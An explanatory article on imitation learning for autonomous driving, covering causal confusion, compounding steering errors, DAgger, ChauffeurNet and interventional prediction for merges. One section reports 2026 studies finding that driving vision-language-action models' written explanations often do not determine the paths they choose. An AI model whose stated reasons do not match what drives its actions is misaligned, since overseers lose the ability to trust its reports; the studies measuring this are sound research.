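A car's own speed is a more realistic source of confusion than a dashboard light, because almost any developer would think of giving it to the planner. Zheng and colleagues deliberately left it out of theirs. When they added the car's speed, acceleration and rate of turning, the planner's closed-loop score fell from 89.2 to 78.7 out of 100 on nuPlan, a benchmark built from real driving. They suggest that this information "may lead to learning shortcuts". Hiding it at random during training raised the score to 82.9, but leaving it out worked best.

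A driver needs to know the car's speed to judge when to brake. Canevaro and colleagues found that information about the car's own motion can help or hurt a policy, depending on how the policy learns. When they trained one network by behaviour cloning, adding this information lowered its score from 54.9 to 53.6. The score of a second network with a different design fell from 61.3 to 54.8. They then trained the first network by letting it drive in simulation, with a reward for staying close to the human's path and speed, and the same information raised its score from 78.8 to 90.4.

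A likely explanation is that once the policy has to drive, it can't keep its reward high just by continuing the current motion. If the car is drifting toward the curb and the policy lets it drift, the car ends up far from the human's path and the reward falls. The policy can still use the car's speed, but it also has to use information about the road. Canevaro and colleagues offer a similar explanation as a hypothesis, and their scores alone don't prove it.

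Including the car's own state does not always harm driving, either. *DiffE2E* (2025) reports that removing it from a different planner, which also learned partly by imitation, lowered that planner's driving score in CARLA. Developers therefore cannot assume that leaving out speed will help, and they have to test it in closed loop for each design.

### Using gaze as a clue

Where drivers look gives some indication of what they are responding to. In *GABRIL*, Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) recorded people's eye movements as they drove in CARLA. The researchers collected 71 minutes of driving, with 20 demonstrations of each of ten tasks they chose because causal confusion seemed likely.

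The researchers turned the driver's eye movements into a map of where the driver looked in each image, including places the driver looked at shortly before or after. The network was trained to match the driver's action and to respond most strongly to the parts of the image marked on the map. It did not need eye-tracking once it was driving.

The method raised the driving score by 8.2% over plain behaviour cloning on routes from the training data, and by 8.5% on unseen routes with different combinations of weather and lighting. The 76% in the paper's abstract compares the size of this gain with the gain from the next best method. The Atari results are better evidence that the method reduces confusion, because it helped more when there was a misleading signal to ignore. The average improvement was 13% in the normal games and 27% in versions where the screen also displayed the player's previous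 action.

Gaze data can show that a driver looked at a cyclist, but not whether the driver moved over because of the cyclist or decided that there was enough room. It also cannot add objects that the camera missed, such as sandbags. The confusion over speed seems to arise when policies copy past actions, and Banayeeanzade and colleagues note that their method does not deal with such policies.

### Models that state their reasons

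Some recent driving models write a short explanation before they produce a path, such as "nudge right because a stopped truck is blocking the left side of the lane." This could supply the missing reasons, but only if the path depends on the explanation. Several studies in 2026 tested whether it does.

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, edited the explanations of four models while leaving the camera images unchanged. One edit reversed the decision, changing "nudge left" to "nudge right". They measured how far the path moved and subtracted the movement caused by harmless rewording. For scale, they compared the result with the effect of blanking out the cameras.

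Changing the explanation's meaning had the largest effect on NVIDIA's Alpamayo-1.5, but its path still moved at most 19% as far as it did with no camera images. Deleting the explanation or replacing it with meaningless dots had a larger effect on two other models, AutoVLA and ORION, than changing what it said.

The researchers also checked whether each model's path went in its stated direction. AutoVLA's did in 187 of 202 scenes. Alpamayo-1.5's did in 71 of 155, and those of an earlier version, Alpamayo-R1, did in 59 of 121, both about what chance would produce. The test may miss some matches when the change in lane position is small, because it checks only which side the path ends on. A car that nudges left on a road that bends right can still end up on the right. But bends would have to cancel out the nudges almost exactly to explain the whole result, because the typical end points of Alpamayo-1.5's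 "left" and "right" paths were only one centimetre apart.

AutoVLA's explanations nearly always matched the car's path, yet changing their meaning hardly changed the path, so a match is not a good way to judge an explanation. The text and the path probably agreed because the same images and driving instructions produced both. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of these models, notes that some designs generate both from shared visual features, with no explicit link from the explanation to the path. A practical reason for this is that writing out a long explanation takes too much time when the car has to react.

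The most direct way to test the supposed reason for a car's lane position is to remove that reason and see whether the car moves back. Manalu and colleagues did this by erasing objects from the camera images. The models' explanations no longer included the erased object, but their paths did not always match the new explanations.

Oh and Lee (2026), in *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, ran a similar test on videos of accidents. They hid either the object that caused the accident, an irrelevant object or a patch of background, and asked people and models whether the car should stop, slow down or keep going. People changed their answers mainly when the cause was hidden. Most of the models changed theirs about equally often in all three cases, and one did so 46% of the time whatever was hidden. These were small open models, with one to seven billion parameters, so larger ones may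 do better.

Training can strengthen the link between a model's explanation and the path it chooses. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) had a person review 200 driving samples from two versions of an Alpamayo model, one with extra reinforcement learning. The extra training often improved the path even when the explanation stayed the same or got worse. They then trained a model with a reward for explanations that fitted the scene, were consistent from step to step and matched the path. In artificially altered scenes with rare events, its response to the change was 1.6 times that of a leading model. However, the reward measures only whether the explanation and the path are consistent, and AutoVLA shows that they can be consistent without one causing the other.

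### Curb strikes in Teslas

In April 2024, several Tesla owners complained that the company's learned driving software, sold as Full Self-Driving, was running their cars into curbs. Jalopnik's *Tesla Owners Complain 'Full-Self Driving' Keeps Driving Their Cars Into Curbs* collects posts about versions 12.3.3 and 12.3.4. One owner's car hit a curb while turning right, and another owner reported a repair bill of nearly $3,000. A third thought the car kept too close to curbs and other vehicles on two drives, but trusted the software until the third drive went wrong.

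The posts do not establish what caused the curb strikes, so the strikes may not be a real case of the error in the sandbag example. The posts also don't establish that the problem was new, and earlier versions had hit curbs for years. Tesla had given owners a free one-month trial of the software in March, so many people were using it for the first time. Jalopnik could not tell whether the update had made curb strikes more common or whether more people were talking about them.

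A policy that copies drivers' paths without their reasons could cause this kind of damage. In a right turn, the rear wheels run closer to the curb than the front ones. If the front wheel of a car with a 2.9-metre wheelbase follows a curve with a radius of 8 metres, the rear wheel cuts inside it by about half a metre. People learn to allow for this in their own cars. A policy that learned a single average path from cars of different sizes would leave too little room when driving the larger ones. But a policy that chose a good path could also hit the curb because of a small steering error, or because the cameras misjudged where the curb was.

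The car's records could help show why a wheel hit a curb. If the planned path crossed a curb that the software had located correctly, the planning was at fault. If the planned path cleared the curb, either the software located the curb wrongly or the car didn't follow the plan. An owner can't tell from a scraped wheel which of these happened. A driver supervising the software has little chance to prevent the scrape, because until the last moment a car about to hit the curb looks much like one turning close to it.

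## How small steering errors build up near a curb

Small steering errors add up as a car drives and can make it hit a curb that its planned path would have cleared. Policies trained on human driving are especially prone to this. People seldom stray far from their usual position in a lane, so recordings of their driving contain few examples of how to get back to it.

Researchers call the underlying problem covariate shift, the difference between the situations in the training data and those the car meets when it drives itself. ("Covariate" is a statistical term for an input.) While a person drives, their steering determines which situations the sensors record next, but once the policy drives, its own steering does.

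Suppose a policy is driving with a curb on its right and steers slightly further right than a person would. Half a second later, the car is a few centimetres closer to the curb than in almost any recording of human driving. The policy has little training data for this position, so its next error is likely to be larger. If it steers back too weakly, the car keeps moving toward the curb, where the policy has even less data and its error is likely to grow again.

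*An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) describes a policy that left the road in this way in a racing game. The usual explanations for bad predictions did not fit. The policy's simple linear formula could predict the human's steering well enough, its errors on recordings held back from training were close to those on the training data, and even a very large set of recordings did not fix the problem.

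### How quickly the margin runs out

At 10 metres per second (22 mph), a car whose heading is off by 0.5 degrees moves sideways at

10 × sin 0.5° ≈ 0.087 metres per second

A car travelling at 10 metres per second and pointed about half a degree toward the curb uses up a 1-metre margin in about 11 seconds and a 0.3-metre margin in about 3.4 seconds. A car that keeps 0.3 metres from the curb before a right turn has less than a third as long to correct the same error as one that keeps 1 metre away. Slowing to 5 metres per second for the turn gives it about 6.9 seconds.

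That calculation assumes that the front wheels point straight ahead. If they point 0.1 degrees too far to the right, the car follows a gentle curve and its sideways movement speeds up. With a wheelbase of 2.9 metres and a speed of 10 metres per second, it moves about 0.03t² metres sideways in t seconds. It crosses the 0.3-metre margin in 3.2 seconds and the 1-metre margin in 5.8 seconds, so the wider margin adds less time than it did with a fixed heading error.

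A policy chooses a new action many times a second, so it has plenty of chances to correct itself. What matters is whether its corrections shrink the car's offset from the right path or enlarge it. A simple model is

next offset = k × present offset + new error

where k is the factor by which the car and the policy together multiply an existing offset at each step. Suppose that each step adds a new error of 1 millimetre to the right. If k is 0.95, the offset levels off at 2 centimetres. If k is 1, so that the policy neither corrects the offset nor adds to it, the car is 10 centimetres out after 100 steps. If k is 1.05, it is 2.6 metres out.

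Behaviour cloning trains a policy to match the driver's actions in recorded situations, where offsets are small. It does not measure k, the factor by which an offset is multiplied at each step. Two policies with the same tiny training error can therefore have values of k on either side of 1, so that one shrinks an offset while the other lets it grow.

### What one early mistake can cost

Ross and Bagnell (2010) calculated how much these errors can add up in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. In a drive of T decisions, each decision carries a penalty between 0 and 1, where 1 might mean being off the road. In situations the human driver meets, the policy chooses a different action from the driver's with an average probability of ε per decision.

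Until its first mistake, the policy is in exactly the situations the driver would have been in. The chance that the first mistake comes at step t is therefore at most ε_t, the policy's error rate at that step of the driver's own drives. After the mistake, nothing in the training data limits what the policy does, so in the worst case it pays the full cost of 1 at every remaining step. Adding up the possibilities gives

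extra cost ≤ Σ ε_t × (T − t + 1) ≤ T × Σ ε_t = T²ε

If a drive has T = 100 steps and the policy has an ε = 0.001 chance of making a mistake at each step, it makes a mistake in at most one drive in ten. If that mistake ruins all 100 steps, the average is at most T²ε = 10 ruined steps per drive. If each mistake ruined only the step on which it happened, the average would be Tε = 0.1. Doubling the length of the drive quadruples the first figure but only doubles the second.

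The loss can come very close to this limit. *Imitation Learning & Behavioral Cloning* (Janson, 2024) gives an example with three situations. The expert's first action leads to a good situation, where the expert stays and earns 1 point per step. The policy would copy the expert perfectly in that situation, but it gets the first action wrong with probability Tε. That mistake puts it in a situation the expert never visited, where it keeps choosing wrongly. Its average error in the expert's situations is exactly ε, yet it loses εT(T − 1) points on average, or 9.9 with the numbers above.

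T²ε is an upper limit, not a forecast. A policy that makes 20 decisions a second makes 1,200 in a minute, and T²ε is then 1,440, more than the largest penalty possible for the whole drive. Bagnell suggests reading T as the number of steps over which one mistake can go on causing others. A small swerve may stop mattering within a second or two on an open road, but beside a curb it may burst a tyre, which affects the rest of the drive.

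### Having the driver correct the policy

The T²ε limit comes from what happens after the first mistake, so one remedy is to teach the policy how to act in the situations that follow. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) proposed a method for this called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". It starts with a policy trained on ordinary demonstrations. That policy then drives while the expert indicates the right action at every moment but does not control the car. The developers add these situations and the expert's actions to the earlier data, train a new policy on all of it, and repeat. If one policy drifts toward the curb, the next one trains on views from beside the curb, paired with the expert's steering for each view.

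The cost of a mistake now depends on how well the expert could recover from it. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the cost of a drive if the expert takes over immediately afterward. Compare a drive in which the expert takes over after ten steps with one in which the expert takes over after eleven. They differ in a single decision, so the second costs at most u more, and only if the policy chose differently from the expert at that step. Moving the takeover through all T steps in this way gives

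extra cost ≤ uTε

where ε is now the error rate in the situations that the policy itself creates. With u = 1 and the earlier numbers, the limit is 0.1 instead of 10.

This guarantee holds only if the expert can recover from errors, which may not be possible near a curb. If one bad action puts a wheel into the curb and ends the drive, u can be as large as T, and the limit returns to 10. The policy must also be able to reach a low error on the enlarged mixture of situations, which is harder than copying tidy driving. The training method must have "no regret", meaning that over many rounds its average error approaches that of the best single policy for all the data. Mathematicians have proved this for simple models but not for deep networks, although Bagnell reports that DAgger often works well without the proof. The number of rounds must grow roughly in proportion to uT, and the guarantee covers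 the best policy in the series, which may not be the last.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in Super Tux Kart, on a track floating in space where a kart can fall off anywhere. A person supplied the steering, and each round added one lap of data, or about 1,000 examples. A policy trained only on laps the person drove did not improve with more laps, because they were nearly all alike. Bagnell reports that this policy failed three or four times a lap. The policy trained with DAgger almost never fell off after five rounds and never fell off after fifteen.

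In a second game, Super Mario Bros., the expert was a program that always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. The cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles because the demonstrations included no examples of getting free. With DAgger, later rounds of training included this situation, and the policies learned to get out of it.

Bagnell concludes that "one cannot learn to drive a car simply by watching someone else do it". But DAgger is awkward to use with real cars, because someone has to let a half-trained policy steer even as the car drifts toward a curb, and the driver has to judge the right steering without feeling the car respond to it.

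### When the length of the drive stops mattering

The T² penalty was one of the main theoretical arguments for methods like DAgger. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that plain behaviour cloning can avoid the penalty if it uses the logarithmic objective described earlier, the average of log π(a | s).

Their proof counts drives instead of steps. It uses the share of drives that contain at least one action on which the policy and the expert disagree. The two drives are identical until the first disagreement, so this share is the same whether the expert or the policy is driving, and the calculation doesn't need to account for covariate shift. If R is the difference between the best and worst possible scores for a whole drive, the policy's average score is at most R times this share below the expert's.

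Training on the logarithmic objective amounts to fitting whole drives, and it keeps the share of drives with a disagreement low. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, the result is

extra cost ≤ 8R × log(2|Π| / δ) / n

Here n is the number of demonstrated drives, |Π| is the number of different policies that training can choose from, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. T does not appear in the formula, so if each drive is scored only as a success or failure (R = 1), the number of demonstrations needed is the same for drives of 100 steps and 1,000 steps. With a million candidate policies and a 1% chance of failure, about 1,530 demonstrations reduce the extra cost to 0.1. If every step has its own score, R equals T and the extra cost grows in proportion to T rather than T².

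Ross and Bagnell start from a given error rate per step, and a policy with a rate of 0.001 can still ruin one in ten 100-step drives. Foster and colleagues start from a given number of demonstrations and show that keeping ruined drives rare need not take more demonstrations when the drives are longer. They also trained policies to control a simulated walking robot and to play an Atari game, and the policies did no worse relative to the expert on longer tasks.

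The guarantee requires the policy to use the same network at every step, as nearly all driving policies do. It also requires one of the candidate policies to match the expert exactly, which is much harder to satisfy with human drivers. A driver may move over for broken glass that is missing from the policy's input, and then no candidate can match the driver exactly. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) studied this case in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* and found that the length of the drive matters again. They measured the distance between two policies by comparing the probabilities each gives to whole drives. Even if the closest candidate's squared distance from the expert is only 0.001, training on the logarithmic objective can select a candidate whose squared distance is larger by a factor of order T.

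Rohatgi and colleagues also proved that no objective that adds up separate errors at each step can avoid growth of this order, including the objectives used in methods like DAgger. Better procedures exist in principle but take too much computation to be practical. The missing reasons discussed in the previous section can therefore make single actions wrong and also let the errors build up over the drive.

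Human drivers' actions also vary, even in identical situations. Foster and colleagues found that the number of demonstrations needed to imitate such experts can again grow with the square of T when every step has its own score.

### Why steering is harder to copy than a choice of direction

The limits of Ross and Bagnell and of Foster and colleagues both count each action as either right or wrong. That suits a choice between left and right at a junction, but a steering angle can take any value. If the person steered 2.00 degrees and the policy steers 2.01, that counts as a mistake. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, show that a learner can get ever closer to an expert's actions as the data grows and still almost never match them exactly. If every mismatch counts as a mistake, ε is 1, and T²ε for a 100-step drive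 is 10,000, although the drive's total cost can be at most 100.

Errors can instead be measured by size. Simchowitz and colleagues found that small errors can then grow exponentially. They constructed systems in which a disturbance dies away both by itself and under the expert's control. In some of these systems, the error of a policy that copies the expert still grows at least in proportion to 1.05^T over T steps, until it reaches a ceiling. This factor is about 131 for 100 steps and about 17,000 for 200.

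The construction uses two possible systems, each with its own expert. Each expert's corrections stabilise that expert's system but would destabilise the other, and the demonstrations contain too little information to tell the systems apart. A policy that did nothing would be stable in both, but it would not imitate either expert. A smooth policy that closely imitates the expert will make disturbances grow in at least one of the systems. In the simple model above, this means k is above 1, and the learner cannot detect it from the demonstrations.

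How much this result matters for cars is debatable. It describes the worst case and assumes the learner doesn't know how the system responds to its actions. Engineers know very well how a car responds to steering, and Simchowitz and colleagues point out that a developer who knows this could restrict training to policies that keep the system stable. But engineers know much less about how other drivers will respond to the car.

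The result also covers only policies of a fairly plain kind: smooth ones that use just the present situation, with any randomness the same everywhere. When Simchowitz and colleagues ran several methods on one of their difficult systems, ordinary behaviour cloning built up large errors. A policy based on diffusion did better, and it improved further when it carried out four or eight actions at a time. (Doing nothing at all eventually beat every learned policy, because the system settled down by itself.)

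*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) explains why carrying out several actions at a time, known as action chunking, can help. A badly judged correction makes the next offset larger, which prompts another bad correction. Committing to a short sequence of actions interrupts this loop and gives a naturally stable system time to settle. If the sequences are long enough, the error over the whole task stays within a fixed multiple of the training error, however long the task is. The policy has to carry out each sequence without revising it, so predicting several steps and then replanning after the first does not give the same protection.

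A car that drifts from its position in the lane does not return on its own. If it is heading 0.5 degrees toward the curb and the steering wheel is held still, it keeps going toward the curb. Action chunking, in which the policy commits to a sequence of actions at once, is more promising if the policy outputs a path and a separate controller steers the car back whenever it strays from that path. Even then, the car takes longer to react to a pedestrian when the sequence is longer.

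For systems that are not stable by themselves, Simchowitz and colleagues proved that in the worst case, no method that learns only from ordinary expert demonstrations can keep errors from growing exponentially. Zhang and colleagues show that a simple change to the data is enough to solve this. While the expert is in control, software adds small random disturbances to the commands, so that the system strays a little and the expert has to bring it back. The software records the expert's original commands, and the developers mix these drives with undisturbed ones. They need only one round of collection, whereas DAgger returns to the expert for more. In tests on simulated running robots, this worked about as well as repeated rounds of expert correction, and sometimes better.

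The proof assumes that the expert can steady the system and that the system responds smoothly. The second assumption holds reasonably well while a car drifts toward a curb, but fails when a wheel hits it.

The theoretical results are compatible because they apply to different versions of the problem. Foster and colleagues remove the T² penalty by assuming that the policy can match the expert exactly, which Simchowitz and colleagues rule out for steering angles. Zhang and colleagues avoid the exponential growth by changing either how the policy acts or what the expert demonstrates, both of which Simchowitz and colleagues held fixed. For developers of lane-keeping software, the most useful conclusion is that the recordings should include cars returning to the correct position in the lane.

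### ChauffeurNet

Waymo's researchers had already reached that conclusion by experiment. In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) set out to train a planner to drive a real car by imitation. They used about 26 million examples, equal to about 60 days of continuous driving, after removing highway driving and long periods at a standstill. Other software turned the sensor data into simple pictures from above, which the network used instead of camera images. These covered 80 by 80 metres and showed the road, the traffic lights, the speed limit, the route and the other road users as boxes. Another picture showed where the car had been over the previous eight seconds. The network output ten points for the car to drive through over the next two seconds, and a controller turned these into steering and acceleration.

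The first problem was causal confusion, which came from the picture of the car's past positions. A network could predict a stop at a stop sign by continuing a slowdown that the human driver had already begun. When driving by itself, it would then never start to slow down. Bansal and colleagues removed the past positions from half of the training examples, which forced the network to use other inputs.

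A network trained by pure imitation still drove poorly, and it got stuck behind cars parked on narrow streets or ran into them. To fix this without having drivers correct a faulty policy, Bansal and colleagues altered the recordings. In the middle of a stretch of recorded driving, they moved the car's position by up to half a metre in each direction and turned its heading by up to 60 degrees. Then they fitted a smooth path that returned the car to its original course. This gave the network examples of returning to the lane that no driver had demonstrated. They gave the altered examples a tenth of the weight of real ones in training so that the network would not learn to swerve.

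Pomerleau had already altered recordings to create artificial examples around 1990. A similar method adds disturbances to an expert's commands, so that a person demonstrates the recovery. ChauffeurNet's recovery paths came from curve-fitting instead, and some of them ran off the road or through other vehicles.

Bansal and colleagues kept those bad paths deliberately and added penalties for them. The collision penalty was the average, over all the pixels in the picture, of

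B(x, y) × Obj(x, y)

where B is the network's probability that the car will cover a pixel, and Obj is 1 if another road user is there and 0 otherwise. A similar penalty applied to every pixel that was not road, which taught the network to stay off curbs. Without the altered recordings these penalties would have had little effect. The human drivers had no collisions, so a network that had learned to stay close to their paths would rarely have triggered a penalty. A car that normally drives 0.3 metres from the curb, on the other hand, is over it after a half-metre shift to the right.

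The last addition switched off the imitation part of the objective for a random half of the examples, leaving only the penalties and some related training tasks. For comparison, another version kept imitation on for every example but gave it half the weight.

All the versions handled stop signs, red lights and ordinary lane-following in simulation. Bansal and colleagues then tested them on harder tasks, with 20 variations of each. In one task, the car had to get past a parked vehicle, and in another it approached a bend after starting out of position and at the wrong angle.

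| Training | Hit the parked car | Recovered from the displaced start |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation only | About half the time | Never |
| With altered paths | About half the time | About half the time |
| With altered paths and penalties | About half the time | About half the time |
| The same, with imitation at half weight | About half the time | Always |
| The same, with imitation switched off for half the examples | 10% | Always |

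The altered paths clearly made recovery possible, since pure imitation did not recover from a single displacement. Passing the parked car required all the changes together. The final version's 10% collision rate represents two collisions in 20 variations, and in some variations the car approached so fast that perhaps no driver could have got around. In a third task, where it came up behind a slow car, the final version twice tried to pass and grazed the left edge of the road. The version with imitation at half weight handled those cases better.

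In an open-loop test on 10,000 recorded examples, the pure imitation planner produced paths closer to the human's than the final version did, even though the final version drove far better. Every example started from where the human had been, so the planner never had to recover from an error. When Bansal and colleagues displaced the car in the test examples, pure imitation did worse than the version trained on altered paths.

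The researchers also tested the final version in a real car, where it handled stop signs and turns and stayed on its path for long periods. But they judged it not yet fully competitive with conventional planning software. It sometimes got stuck while edging past obstacles, and its limited view made it poor at merging from side roads. They expected practice in simulation, perhaps with rewards, to improve it the most.

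### Newer tests in closed loop

More recent planners still run off the road, including in many of the failed turns Gao and colleagues recorded. Accumulated steering errors would cause this, but so would misjudging where the road edge is.

Drift is not inevitable, though. Kieto (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA*, trained a small network by plain behaviour cloning on about 3.3 hours of driving by the simulator's autopilot. The network then drove for hours without a collision, including on routes outside its training data. It made 20 decisions a second, so each hour included 72,000 chances to start drifting. Kieto also saw the car leave its lane or the road, steer back and carry on. The network could follow a curved road with several lanes in a town outside its training data, although it had been trained only on two-lane streets.

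These are Kieto's observations, not benchmark results, and the task was easy. There was no other traffic and there were no pedestrians. The car also received a line of points along the centre of the lane, taken from the simulator's map and the car's exact position, so it always had a clear signal to steer left if it drifted right. A real car has to estimate its position, and its estimate may be poor in the same places where the curb is hard to detect.

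The training data may also have helped. To vary the routes, Kieto started each recording with the car up to 25 centimetres to one side and up to 3 degrees off its heading, so every demonstration began with a small correction. The network may have learned from these small corrections how to make much larger ones. To test this, Kieto has proposed training networks with and without the displaced starts, placing the car up to 3 metres out of position and up to 30 degrees off its heading, and counting how often each network gets it back into the lane within five seconds. Kieto has not yet run this experiment.

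## Pulling into a gap and predicting that others will yield

A car that steers perfectly can still hit a bus when it merges, because a merge also depends on what the bus driver does. Pulling into a gap often works only if another driver slows down, so the car needs to estimate how likely that is before it pulls out. It could learn to do this from recordings of human driving, which include many merges in which the other driver made room. But people mostly pull out when they have some sign that the other driver will let them in.

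### Why recorded merges mislead

Suppose a set of recordings contains 100 encounters between a car waiting at the curb and a bus coming up behind it. In 30 of them, the bus driver is already giving way and shows it by slowing slightly or flashing the headlights. In the other 70, the bus driver gives no such sign.

| | Encounters | Car pulls out | Bus then yields |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bus already giving way | 30 | 27 | 27 |
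| No sign of giving way | 70 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 100 | 30 | 28 |

The bus yielded after 28 of the 30 merges. A prediction model trained on these recordings, with no input that captured the sign, would estimate a 93% chance that the bus yields.

Suppose a self-driving car pulls out in all 100 encounters. The 30 buses that were giving way still yield. If the other 70 yield at the rate in the table, one in three, that adds about 23 more, so the car gets its gap only about 53% of the time.

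The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation for this difference. P(yield | merge) is the probability that a bus yields, given that someone was seen to merge. P(yield | do(merge)) is the probability that it yields if the car merges regardless of the signs. Predictions of the first kind are conditional and those of the second kind are interventional. In the example,

P(yield | merge) = 1 × 27/30 + 1/3 × 3/30 ≈ 0.93

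P(yield | do(merge)) = 1 × 30/100 + 1/3 × 70/100 ≈ 0.53

Nine in ten of the buses that people pulled out in front of were already giving way, compared with three in ten of all the buses. The two groups differ only in this mix of drivers. In both groups, drivers who are giving way always yield, and the others yield a third of the time.

The 53% depends on two assumptions. The first is that the model cannot detect the sign. If it could, it would correctly predict 100% for buses that gave the sign and 33% for the rest. The second is that the one-in-three rate, which comes from only three merges, holds for all 70 buses. The people who pulled out without a clear sign may have picked the buses most likely to yield, in which case the true rate is lower. If it were one in ten, the car would get its gap 37% of the time. As in the sandbag example, more recordings of the same kind would not help.

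In 100 encounters, the human drivers in the example twice pulled out in front of a bus that didn't yield. A cloned policy that matched their overall rate of merging but couldn't detect the sign would pull out at random in 30 encounters, and in 14 of those the bus wouldn't yield. A planner that pulled out whenever the predicted chance of yielding was above 90% would do so in all 100, and in 47 the bus wouldn't yield. Not all of these errors would cause collisions, since either vehicle might still stop. As with the hidden reasons for lane position, the cause is missing information, but here it distorts a forecast of someone else's behaviour.

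The car's own movement can then make the forecast worse. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, illustrates this with a game from *Shaking the foundations* (2021) in which a prize is hidden in a box. A model learns from recordings of an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens the right box, but the recordings leave out what the expert knew. When the model later picks a box itself, it predicts a prize inside, because every box opened in the recordings contained one. *Shaking the foundations* calls such errors delusions, because the model treats its own action as evidence about the world.

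The remedy in that paper is to treat the action as an intervention. Starting to pull out must not raise the merging car's estimate that the bus is giving way, though the estimate may rise if the bus slows. The paper adds that the problem disappears when no hidden factor links the actions to the outcomes. It also suggests that many practical tasks may be largely free of this problem. Merging is probably not one of them, because drivers rely so much on small signals from each other.

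### When the model gives the plan away

A prediction can also be overconfident when nothing is hidden. Planning often requires predicting how another driver would respond to a particular move. In *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction*, Tolstaya, Mahjourian and colleagues (2021) trained a network to do this on recordings of 19 million traffic scenes. In 95% of the training examples, they gave the network the path that one vehicle later took, and it predicted the paths of the vehicles around it. Providing that path reduced the network's average error by about 10%.

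A driver's later movements partly result from what others did earlier. For example, a driver who sees a bus slow down may then accelerate into the gap. A network that receives the driver's whole path can infer from the acceleration in the third second that the bus slowed in the first, which helps it reconstruct a recorded drive. But when a planner supplies a path that the car hasn't driven yet, the network still predicts that the bus will slow early, even though nothing has happened to make it slow.

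Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka (2022), in *Interventional Behavior Prediction*, compare this to assuming that the other driver knows the plan in advance. They distinguish two probabilities:

p(h | h₀, r₀, r)

p(h | h₀, r₀, do(r))

h is the path of a human-driven car, r is the path of a robot car, and h₀ and r₀ are their starting positions and speeds. The first is the probability of the human's path among drives in which the robot's path turned out to be r. The second, which a planner needs, is the probability of the human's path if the robot follows r whatever the human does.

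Tang and colleagues simulated a human-driven car and a robot car approaching a point where their paths cross. Both started 15 metres from that point, the human at 8 metres per second and the robot at 5. The simulated human followed a standard formula for how drivers adjust their speed, with some random variation, and gave way whenever the robot was due to reach the crossing first. The robot planned to accelerate at 5 metres per second squared until it reached 10 metres per second.

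In the conditional distribution, the human always yielded and the cars never collided. Tang and colleagues then had the robot carry out the plan in 10,000 trials, regardless of what the human did. The human sometimes didn't yield, and when it did, it started slowing much later than in the conditional distribution.

Some arithmetic shows why the delay matters. At the start, the human is due at the crossing in 1.9 seconds and the robot in 3, so the human has no reason to slow down. If the human holds its speed, the robot becomes due first only after 0.75 seconds of hard acceleration. The human is then 9 metres from the crossing, and to stop in that distance it has to brake at

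8² / (2 × 9) ≈ 3.6 metres per second squared

which is more than twice what the formula treats as comfortable. If neither car brakes, they reach the crossing about an eighth of a second apart.

The conditional distribution doesn't capture this because it comes from simulated drives in which both cars follow the same formula. A driver in the robot's place would rarely accelerate that hard toward the crossing unless the other car had already slowed. The drives that match the robot's plan are therefore mostly ones in which the human slowed early.

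Here the model has the position and speed of both cars, so it isn't missing information as it was in the bus example. It errs because it uses later events to predict earlier ones, and the developers can fix this by letting each step of the prediction depend only on what the robot has done up to that point. This doesn't fix the bus example, because in the recordings the first few centimetres of a merge already suggest that the driver saw a sign. A model that takes events strictly in order will therefore still overestimate how often buses yield.

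*MotionLM* (2023) describes a Waymo model that predicts everyone's movements in half-second steps, each based only on the steps before it. According to the paper, this removes some false connections, but recordings alone cannot in general show the effect of an intervention, because of unrecorded factors.

### Why accuracy scores favour the wrong model

*MotionLM* also tested giving its model the other vehicle's whole future path at once. This improved the main accuracy score by 8.2% over predictions that used no information about that path, compared with a 3.7% improvement when the model received the path step by step. Yet the paper describes many of the better-scoring predictions as "nonsensical" when read as reactions to the other vehicle.

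One example is a self-driving car stopped behind another vehicle. In recordings of human driving, when a car in this position moves forward, the vehicle in front has nearly always moved first. A model that receives the car's whole planned path will therefore predict that the vehicle in front will move off whenever the planner proposes to drive forward. The plan looks safe, but the car will hit the vehicle in front if that vehicle stays still.

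Tolstaya and colleagues developed a measure for finding scenes where drivers influence each other. It calculates how much information one vehicle's path gives about the other's. Because the result is the same in both directions, the measure can show that a leader and a follower are closely connected, but not which of them is responding.

Tang and colleagues tested whether this happens with real driving data by examining Trajectron++, a well-known prediction model, on the public nuScenes dataset. The model predicts six seconds ahead and can take the car's future path as an input. They divided that path into three two-second segments and used the Shapley value to measure how much each segment improved the predictions for the first two seconds. This value averages the improvement from adding one segment over every combination of the others. The second and third segments should contribute nothing,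 because nobody can react to a movement that hasn't happened.

The later segments of the future path accounted for 39% of the improvement in average distance error. The path entered the network by three routes, one of which let later positions affect earlier predictions. When Tang and colleagues blocked that route, the later segments' contribution fell to practically zero.

Blocking it made the model look worse on one of the usual scores, which is based on the probability a model gives to the true paths. On this score, the original model did 13.4% better than a version with no information about the car's future, while the corrected model did only 4.8% better. The original and corrected models had the same average distance error. A developer who chose by these scores would prefer the flawed model or see no reason to replace it.

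More recordings won't remove this bias. A test on recorded driving can only compare a prediction with what happened when the driver took a particular path. The driver chose that path in response to the other vehicles, so a model that uses it as a clue to their behaviour will score better. The test never includes the merges that drivers considered and rejected, which are the ones where a car most needs a reliable warning.

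Tang and colleagues suggest that benchmarks first check for the leak and compare accuracy only among models that pass. They call this a minimum requirement because a planner may also propose paths unlike anything in the data, which they recommend checking separately. They did not test how the leak affects driving. The leak may rarely matter on an average street, since few scenes involve close negotiation.

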